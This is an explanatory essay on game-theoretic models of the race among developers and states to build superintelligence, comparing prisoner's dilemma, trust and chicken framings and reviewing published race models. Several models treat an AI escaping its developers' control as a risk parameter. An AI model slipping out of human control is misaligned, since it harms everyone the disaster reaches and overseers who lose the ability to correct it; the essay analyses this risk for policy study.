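# Coordination failures among civilisations about to build superintelligence: what one planet can solve and what it cannot

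## The problem, the players and the basic games

A coordination failure is an outcome that all the parties would swap for another, but that none of them can escape by acting alone. Overgrazed pastures and arms races are familiar examples. A newer one is the race to build superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Suppose several developers on one planet are close to building it. Each can hurry, or wait until people know how to keep such a system under control. Everyone is safer if they all wait. But a company that waits while its rivals hurry may lose its business, and a state may lose its security, so each developer still has a reason to hurry even when all of them can see the danger.

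On Earth, people in the AI industry already describe their position this way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, adds that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace.

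One developer has since delayed training briefly on its own. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He asked the United States to seek coordination with China.

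Civilisations on other planets may also be rushing to build superintelligence. Their AIs could spread through space and meet the ones built on Earth, so it is unclear whether a local solution, one that the developers and states of a single planet reach among themselves, would be enough. Part of the problem may need a universe-wide solution, which works only if other civilisations, or their AIs, act compatibly.

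### Who the counterparties are

A counterparty is any agent whose choice affects how one's choice turns out, whether or not the two can communicate. For a developer on Earth, the obvious counterparties are other developers and states. They can negotiate, send inspectors, and cut each other off from money or computer chips.

Then there are civilisations that Earth, or machines from Earth, could one day meet. Contact might come millions of years from now, long after both sides have built superintelligence. They will be able to talk and fight then, but when each is deciding whether to hurry, neither knows the other exists.

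Finally, some civilisations may be out of reach forever. Nothing travels faster than light, and space is expanding, so a signal that leaves Earth today will never reach most distant galaxies. Two civilisations that far apart can only reason about what the other is likely to do. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft on what humanity might owe to older and more powerful civilisations, suggests that they could still coordinate if each models the other's choices and bases its own on what it expects. Philosophers call such dealings acausal because neither side can physically affect the other.

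| What one side can do | Rivals on the same planet | Civilisations it could one day meet | Civilisations it can never reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Yes | Only after contact | No |
| Inspect | Yes, imperfectly | Only after contact | No |
| Punish or reward | Yes | Only after contact | Not directly |
| Predict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Not directly" leaves room for a possibility that Bostrom raises. A civilisation might care about what happens in places it cannot reach, and another civilisation that controls such a place could treat it well or badly depending on how it predicts the first one behaves.

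Whether any unreachable civilisations exist depends largely on the size of the universe. Astronomers can see only the region whose light has had time to arrive since the Big Bang, a sphere with a radius of about 46 billion light-years. Nothing suggests that matter stops at its edge. The main argument that the universe is far larger than this region comes from geometry. Measurements show that space is very nearly flat. If space is exactly flat or curves the way a saddle does, is much the same everywhere, and does not loop back on itself, then it is infinite, and Bostrom infers that it holds infinitely many civilisations. If it curves slightly the other way, like the surface of a ball, it is finite but must be very big to look so flat from inside. Some theories of cosmic inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the first instant, add a vast or infinite number of further universes.

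All of this is inferred, because nobody can observe what lies beyond the horizon. No instrument can tell perfectly flat space from very slightly curved space, and any conclusion about the whole universe assumes that the rest resembles the part we see. It is fairly safe to infer that the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, but much less safe to infer that it is infinite. Bostrom thinks it arguably unlikely that the observable part contains any other civilisation. Earth may therefore have countless counterparties, all of them too far away ever to reach.

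### Three games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can represent a race as a small table in which two players each choose to wait or hurry. In the table below, each player ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the row player's rank first. The rankings come from *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns 2018), a paper on shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water.

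A cell is a stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, if neither player would do better by switching while the other stays put. We can find the equilibria by checking each cell in turn.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival waits | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You hurry** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Hurrying gets you 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival hurries. The rival reasons the same way, so both hurry and get 2, when both could have had 3 by waiting. This outcome is the only equilibrium. Steven Kuhn points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work, so better information about the rival doesn't help. Promises don't help either, since each side gains by breaking them. Changing the payoffs does help, for example through a penalty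 for hurrying large enough to push the 4 below the 3. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the example of national defence, which everyone would rather let others pay for, and which a state can fund by imposing taxes.

**Trust game (stag hunt)**

| | Rival waits | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **You hurry** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The assurance game's older name, the stag hunt, comes from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each player does best by matching the other's choice to wait or hurry, so there are two equilibria, and both players prefer the one where they wait. A player who expects the other to wait will do so without any threat of punishment, but one who doubts it may hurry.

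If the ranks are treated as amounts and *p* is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and hurrying is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Waiting is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. Kuhn's own version sets a higher threshold. The stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter left alone with the stag gets nothing, so hunting the stag makes sense only if the chance that the other hunter joins in is above three quarters. Adding players makes the problem worse. If success needs all of ten other hunters, and each independently turns up nine times in ten, the chance that all ten come is about 35 percent, so the hare is still the sensible choice even though each hunter is reliable. The remedy is assurance, which in an AI race would mean evidence that the others are waiting.

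**Chicken**

| | Rival waits | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **You hurry** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. The one who swerves loses face, but the worst result for both is that neither swerves. This game also has two equilibria. In each, one side hurries and the other waits, and the players disagree about which is better. Joint waiting is unstable, because a player who is sure the other will wait does better to hurry. The players therefore need an agreement on who waits, perhaps with compensation for that side, or something that holds them both to waiting. Without either, each has a motive to bind itself first, since a driver who visibly cannot steer will win. Between civilisations this can turn into a commitment race, in which all bind themselves too early.

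Bruns shows that swapping the 3s and 4s in the prisoner's dilemma turns it into the trust game, and that swapping the 1s and 2s instead turns it into chicken. In an AI race, the first swap applies when a developer would rather see everyone wait than win against rivals who are waiting. The second applies when a developer considers a joint rush worse than being left behind.

A real race is easy to mislabel. The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game differ in how a developer would act if it were certain that all the others had stopped. Axios called the present race a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer slowing down together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Both points are equally true of the trust game, and the description leaves open what a developer would do if the others stopped. Specialists also disagree. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial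 General Intelligence*, starts by modelling the contest between the United States and China as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that it is a trust dilemma.

There may also be no dilemma. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye advises anyone who sees a conflict between states to suspect "Deadlock" first, a situation where at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual restraint. A developer who wants superintelligence soon, whatever the risk, is racing by choice, so neither inspectors nor assurances will change its mind.

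### What lets a group cooperate

States often keep agreements even though there is no government above them, and Oye set out to explain when they do. Cooperation depends partly on the payoffs. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, found that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is more likely when a player loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others. Cooperation also depends on how many players there are, whether they can see what the others do, whether they will deal with each other again, and whether they can punish those who break agreements.

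The larger the group, the less each member gains from their own restraint. In the public goods game, a standard experiment, each player may put money into a pot, which the organiser triples and shares equally among everyone. Each dollar put in returns 75 cents to its owner when there are four players and 3 cents when there are a hundred, although the group as a whole gains two dollars either way. Some dilemmas are more severe, because one defector can leave the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the philosopher Philip Pettit with drawing attention to them. Pettit's example is disarmament, where a lone holdout can subjugate everyone who has laid down their weapons. A race to superintelligence looks more like disarmament than like the public goods game, at least if the first system to arrive can dominate the rest, because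 one developer who goes ahead could then undo the benefit of everyone else's waiting.

Repeating a game can make cooperation worthwhile because players can punish cheating in later rounds. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma above, with a chance *w* of another round after each one. Each waits until the other hurries, then hurries in every later round. A player who keeps waiting collects 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A player who cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Waiting yields at least as much when *w* is one half or more. In effect, the repeated game is then a trust game in which joint waiting is one equilibrium. But the threat works only if each player can tell that the other has cheated and can still respond. According to Oye, states can deliberately improve their ability to recognise defection and respond to it.

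On Earth, the leading developers are few and face each other repeatedly as they develop new models, which helps them cooperate. But if whoever finishes first can no longer be punished, *w* drops towards zero in the last round, just when the gain from cheating is largest, and players who foresee this have less reason to cooperate in earlier rounds. Civilisations that can never meet lack all the usual supports for cooperation. They do not know how many others there are, cannot watch each other, and have no second round or direct way to punish cheating. If they can cooperate at all, they need another basis for it, and the only serious candidate comes from a dispute about what it means to choose rationally.

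### Playing against a copy of oneself

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, your rival is an exact copy of you, facing the same payoff table in a separate room. Since the copy will follow the same reasoning you do, should you wait?

If you reason causally, you consider only what your choice brings about. The copy is in another room, and nothing you do will affect it. If the chance that it waits is *r*, then waiting is worth 3*r* + 1(1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*, and hurrying is worth 4*r* + 2(1 − *r*), or 2 + 2*r*. Hurrying is better by 1 whatever *r* is, so you and the copy both hurry, and you each get 2.

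An evidential reasoner also considers what a choice indicates about the choices of similar agents. Your waiting is excellent evidence that the copy is waiting too, so you disregard the two cells of the table where your choices differ. That leaves 3 for waiting and 2 for hurrying, so you wait. The likeness does not have to be perfect. If *q* is the chance that the other player does the same as you, whichever you choose, then waiting is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, and hurrying is worth 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 2*q*. An evidential reasoner therefore waits when *q* is above three quarters.

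That threshold depends heavily on the stakes. Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a version in which each player either sends the other a million dollars or takes a thousand for himself. It is still a prisoner's dilemma, because the thousand is extra money whatever the other player does. An evidential reasoner values sending at *q* million and taking at (1 − *q*) million plus a thousand, so he prefers to send once *q* passes 50.05 percent, which requires only a barely detectable likeness between the players.

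Philosophers have argued over this since the 1970s and still disagree. They have mostly used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle with the same payoffs about a reliable predictor and two boxes of money. The causal camp argues that the other player's move is fixed independently of yours, so cooperating gives up a thousand dollars. The evidential camp replies that its members get a million each when they play against their own copies.

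For a causal reasoner, civilisations that Earth can never reach have no bearing on whether to hurry, however many there are. They may matter to an evidential reasoner, because some of them may think enough like us for our choice to be evidence about theirs. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that such reasoners benefit each other's values for that reason. But an alien developer is a harder case than a copy in the next room. It has a different body, history and set of rivals, and may not see its options as "wait" and "hurry" at all, so *q* could be close to one half, where your choice is no evidence about the alien's.

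## The case that competitors cannot stop racing

On one view, the race on Earth will continue even if everyone in it understands the danger. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement to slow down is very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange as the starting point for an economic model of such races.

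If competitors cannot stop racing, further warnings will do little, because the people racing have already heard them. But anyone who holds this view has to explain why a person who expects a disaster would help cause it. Economists and game theorists have built several models in which each player knows the risk, counts the disaster as its own loss, and still races.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

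Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

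Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the trailing team can overtake it with a safety level just under *s* − Δ, which gives the trailing team an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Overtaking therefore pays when

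*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*.

If the leader sets its safety level above Δ/*e*, the trailing team will cut its own precautions and win. At Δ/*e*, the trailing team no longer gains by overtaking, and the leader has no reason to cut further because it is already winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and add that the leader can take every precaution if its lead, Δ, is at least as large as *e*.

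With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80 percent chance of disaster. Lowering the enmity to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.5. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the trailing team could win with a safety level of almost 0.6. It would prefer to do so, because winning would be worth almost 0.6 to it and letting the leader win only 0.48. When the leader's safety level is 0.5, both options are worth 0.3 to the trailing team.

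This leaves both teams worse off when *e* is 0.4. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win and would get 1 instead of 0.5, and the trailing team would get 0.6 instead of 0.3. But the trailing team could then get almost 0.8 by cutting its precautions and overtaking, so the leader can't count on it to hold back. When *e* is 1, the trailing team gets nothing whether the leader's AI works or fails, so it would need something other than a safer race in return for holding back.

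Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk for any number of teams, with capabilities that vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with corner-cutting. The table uses their formulas with µ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
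| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. If the teams know everyone's capabilities, this is because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller in a larger field. If they know nothing, it is because a team's corner-cutting causes a disaster only if that team wins, and one of five equal teams expects to win only a fifth of the time. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

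In the model, teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Once teams learn more, those that find they are weak take risks to catch up, and a leader that finds a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. This is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be more open about their progress. But the model deals with information about how capable teams are, while an agreement would need information about whether they are keeping to it.

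The model is weaker evidence for the pessimistic view than it may appear, because it assumes the teams cannot make a deal when they choose their safety levels. It describes what happens without an agreement and leaves open whether the teams could reach one. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging projects and considering agreements that would let the teams escape the equilibrium.

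### When the damage cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that when a disaster would hurt all competitors equally, its size does nothing to deter the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster does hurt all firms equally in *Racing to the Precipice*, where it leaves each with a payoff of zero.

Tan considers two states that are about to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work that people do. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI that works as intended is worth *V*, and the chance that it does is π. If it fails, each state suffers damage *D*. The leader also pays an investment cost *I*, and the follower receives a share *S* of the benefits, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

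- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The leader's payoff minus the follower's is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. If *S* is below one half, leading has the higher payoff whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

Leading is worth more than nothing only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), and this threshold does rise with the damage. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where each state would rather lead than follow even though it expects a net loss from leading.

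If *V* = 100, π = 0.6, *D* = 200, *I* = 10 and *S* = 0, leading is worth 60 − 80 − 10 = −30 and following is worth −80. A state that expects its rival to deploy will therefore go first, because that leaves it 50 better off. If the damage doubles to 400, leading is worth −110 and following −160, so the difference is still 50. But the suicide region grows, because the upper limit on *V* rises from 150 to 283 while the lower limit stays at 16.7.

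Tan's condition for the region to exist contains a small error. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) gives the correct condition, *D* > *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)). If the follower gets nothing, any expected damage is enough.

The states could do better by waiting, since Tan assumes π rises with time spent on safety research. In the first example, if both waited until π was 0.9, leading would be worth 60 and following −20. But a state that waits risks becoming the follower today.

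The incentive to race grows if each state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose a state puts its own chance of success at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5. In the first example, following is then worth −100, and the advantage of leading grows from 50 to 70. The damage *D* no longer cancels out and instead pushes the state towards racing, so doubling *D* raises the advantage to 90. Tan sees this reasoning among the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has justified competing by a belief that he would handle the technology more safely than others.

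Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require the leader to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed an unsafe system. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to align the leader's choice with the interests of both states, and Tan accepts that no company or state could afford this if the disaster is global. Alternatively, the states could agree in advance to share the benefits. In the first example, the follower's share would have to be about 47 percent to close the suicide region.

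However, Tan compares leading only with following and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. If that is worth zero to both, it is better than the −30 from leading, and a state that expects its rival to wait should wait too. This makes the suicide region a trust game. Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons illustrates this, because a state that holds back from a first strike survives if its enemy also holds back, so greater damage does deter an attack.

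Tan's defence is that the AGI race has already begun, so each side should assume the other is accelerating. That may be true, but Tan takes for granted much of what the pessimist needs to show.

### Stopping first

Fudenberg and Koh let the players decide whether to stop, so their model can show when two firms will fail to stop even though both would like to. Each firm improves its technology until it chooses to stop, and cannot start again afterwards. The further the more advanced firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. While the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other also stops.

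If each firm sees at once when the other has stopped, the race ends, but it can end very late. A firm keeps going as long as the profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped outweighs the added risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms that could commit to stopping together would do best to stop after about 1.0 units of time, when the chance that a disaster has already happened is 22 percent. In an equilibrium of the competitive game, both stop at about 3.5 units, when that chance is 78 percent.

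A firm may also take time to learn that its rival has stopped. Until it does, the rival falls behind and the firm keeps raising the risk for both. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium where neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. This gives the pessimist a reason to doubt that if one firm stopped, the other would follow.

Distrust can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. They look at a case where two rational firms would each prefer to stop immediately if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

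This supports the pessimistic view better than Tan's argument does, because the race follows from the firms' doubts about each other. But it also makes the outcome depend on how much the firms trust each other, which can change.

### When accelerating pays whatever the rival does

The pessimist's case is easier to make if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer will then hurry even if it is sure that the others have stopped. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race takes this form. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If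 only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AGI or a war between great powers.

If your rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises your chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but also lowers your payoff by *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and a trust game if *c* is larger. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 24. The table shows your payoff with *c* below and above 24.

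| Choices | *c* = 10 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Only you accelerate | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| Only your rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

In the left-hand column, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, while in the right-hand column it is better only if the rival accelerates. In that case it is better by the same 24 points, and would be even if *c* were a thousand. You lose *c* once your rival accelerates, whatever you do, so *c* cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model. A bigger danger can make joint restraint stable, but joint racing remains stable however big the danger is.

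Still, Abraham and colleagues reach a more hopeful result than Tan. In their model, the United States and China would have reason to cooperate if both came to believe that the risks outweighed the advantage of being first and each could check what the other was doing. Tan replies that the model describes countries choosing before the race starts, when restraint is still an option.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. In each round there is a chance *p* that nobody reaches AGI, in which case the countries collect what their ordinary AI progress has earned. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, joint restraint is stable when it earns a country more per round than accelerating alone would, by at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times the net gain from accelerating. That net gain is 14 in the left-hand column of the table, so restraint has to earn about 1.6 more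 per round when *p* is 0.9, and 14 more when *p* is 0.5. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

If the countries can respond to each other, they can also threaten, as in the repeated game described earlier, to accelerate forever once either breaks an agreement. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the threat works as long as joint restraint is better for them per round than joint acceleration.

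Root reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the United States and China in a later RAND paper. Cooperation would give both countries the highest economic growth, but if the game is played only once, the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds the prospect of "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike. Each makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which often helps players cooperate. Conditions that could support cooperation on nonproliferation appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

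Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, puts the AI race in a wider class of problems that also includes long working hours. Firms that become more productive could let people work less, but competition pushes them to produce more instead. Dasdan looks for five conditions:

1. Several actors make their own decisions, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
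3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Something stands in the way of enforcement, such as the lack of a central authority or of any reliable way to monitor the actors.

If the third and fourth conditions hold, universal racing is the only equilibrium when the actors play the game once. Earlier versions of the paper also claimed that this outcome would persist over time, but in the November 2026 version Dasdan presents that claim as a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

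Dasdan does prove when a threat to resume racing can keep everyone to an agreement. Let *G* be what an actor gains by cheating once, *v* what it loses per round if restraint collapses, ψ the chance that the others detect the cheating, and δ the weight the actor gives to the next round relative to this one. The threat works if (1 − δ)*G* ≤ δψ*v* for every actor. For the ranks in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, *G* and *v* are both 1. δ must then be at least one half if detection is certain, as before, and at least 0.91 if the others detect cheating only one time in ten.

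Dasdan does not measure δ or ψ, so we cannot tell from this argument whether an AI agreement would hold. On an index of how severe such problems are, Dasdan gives AI governance the highest score, above climate change and nuclear weapons, but the scores are one author's judgements and add little to the argument. The same goes for the third condition, which Dasdan says the AI race meets only if the payoffs are of the right kind.

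### Whether holding back makes anyone safer

Much of the pessimistic case depends on the claim that one developer holding back does not reduce the danger if the others continue. For Tan, the expected damage is the same whether a state leads or follows, unless one state is safer than the other. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries suffer the full harm *c* even if only one accelerates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the level of risk depends on the more advanced firm, so when one of two equal firms stops, the danger keeps growing until the other stops too. Armstrong and colleagues do allow a careful leader to reduce the risk, but only while it can stay ahead.

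This assumption is reasonable if a single reckless project is enough to cause the disaster and is sure to go ahead. It is less reasonable if each project adds its own danger. If two projects each had an independent 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 64 percent, and either developer could reduce it to 40 percent by dropping out.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In their example, suppose each country's cost is 10 when one accelerates and 40 when both do. If your rival accelerates, you now get 26 by holding back and only 20 by accelerating too, so the game becomes chicken. If the costs are 40 and 80 instead, holding back is better whatever the rival does. In general, when your rival accelerates, accelerating too is better only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is larger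 than the extra cost from a second racer.

Restraint could also reduce the danger by changing what the rival does. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the idea that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes one's opponents more likely to race. A payoff table in which both sides choose at the same moment leaves this effect out. If the effect is strong, a country that accelerates to protect itself from a reckless rival may help make its rival reckless. The models in which pausing is the better choice give weight to harms of this kind.

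## The case that self-interest can halt the race

On the opposite view, companies and states could stop racing out of self-interest alone, without a world government to force them. People who hold this view think the race is often a trust game, in which a developer who was sure the others had stopped would want to stop too.

If your only rival has stopped, self-interest favours stopping too when the risk of disaster is high enough. Let a world where nobody builds superintelligence be worth 0 to you, building it successfully 1, and a disaster −*D*. If the chance of disaster is *r*, going ahead is worth (1 − *r*) − *rD*, which is more than 0 only when *r* is below 1/(1 + *D*). If a disaster would be four times as bad as success would be good, you should stop when the risk is above 20 percent, and the threshold falls to 5 percent if it would be nineteen times as bad. How bad it would be to lose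 the race makes no difference here, because you can't lose to a rival that has stopped.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that it would go against each state's interests. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this with a model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that races keeps to ordinary safety standards, and if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which removes the risk but slows it down. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

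- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, falls on both states, so a disaster is worth −*C* to each of them. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, this can be far worse than losing to the most hated rival.
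- Technological uncertainty, σ, weakens the link between being ahead and winning.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formulas one of the two states always builds it, so σ in effect measures how much the winner depends on luck.

The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. But in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale, and the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome in an earlier survey was 31 percent.

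To see how the game changes, suppose the two states are equally capable, *W* is 1, and a state that pauses always loses to one that races. (In the full model, a state that pauses may still win.) If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If only one races, it wins, and gets 1 with probability 0.85 and −*C* with probability 0.15.

| Choices | Your payoff | If *C* = 1 | If *C* = 5 |
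|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only you race | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15*C* | 0.275 | −0.325 |
| Only your rival races | −0.15*C* | −0.15 | −0.75 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, racing is better only if the rival races, so they are in a trust game. The game changes where 0.85 − 0.15*C* equals 0.5, at a *C* of about 2.33. A disaster is then about 2.33 times as far below losing as winning is above it. This threshold is sensitive to the assumed risk of disaster from racing. It would be 9 at a 5 percent risk and 0.67 at 30 percent.

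In the appendix to their paper, Roussel and colleagues derive the general condition for a state to pause when its rival is pausing:

*C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

Here *s* is the safety level of a state that races, 0.85, and *L* is the state's chance of losing if both pause. *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, which measures how much racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses. In the simplified case, *W* is 1, *L* is one half, and *B* is so large that e^(−*B*) vanishes, so the threshold is again 2.33. With σ at 0.1, the threshold for equal rivals falls to 1.59, because a state that races alone can no longer be sure of winning. It falls further, to 0.76 if σ is 0.2, or to 0.81 if σ stays at 0.1 and *W* drops to 0.7.

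A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. Together, the two thresholds for each state divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here, but so do cases where only one state is bent on racing and the other feels it has to follow.
- In Trust, it is stable for both to pause and also for both to race.
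- In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The next table gives the range of *C* for each world, calculated from these formulas with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. The lead is measured on a scale where racing adds 0.15 to capability.

| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
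| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | None | None | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

This refutes the claim that a moratorium must go against a state's interests. But the model's "pause" is very attractive because it removes all the danger and still ends with one of the states getting superintelligence. A real moratorium might last for decades and give neither state anything new. In the simplified case, the threshold for *C* is still 2.33 if a state thinks that going without superintelligence is as good as an even chance of winning safely. The threshold rises to 5.7 if the state thinks that going without it is no better than losing.

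### What the winner would get

People who want the United States to race usually argue that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. It argues that, under these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state that is ahead.

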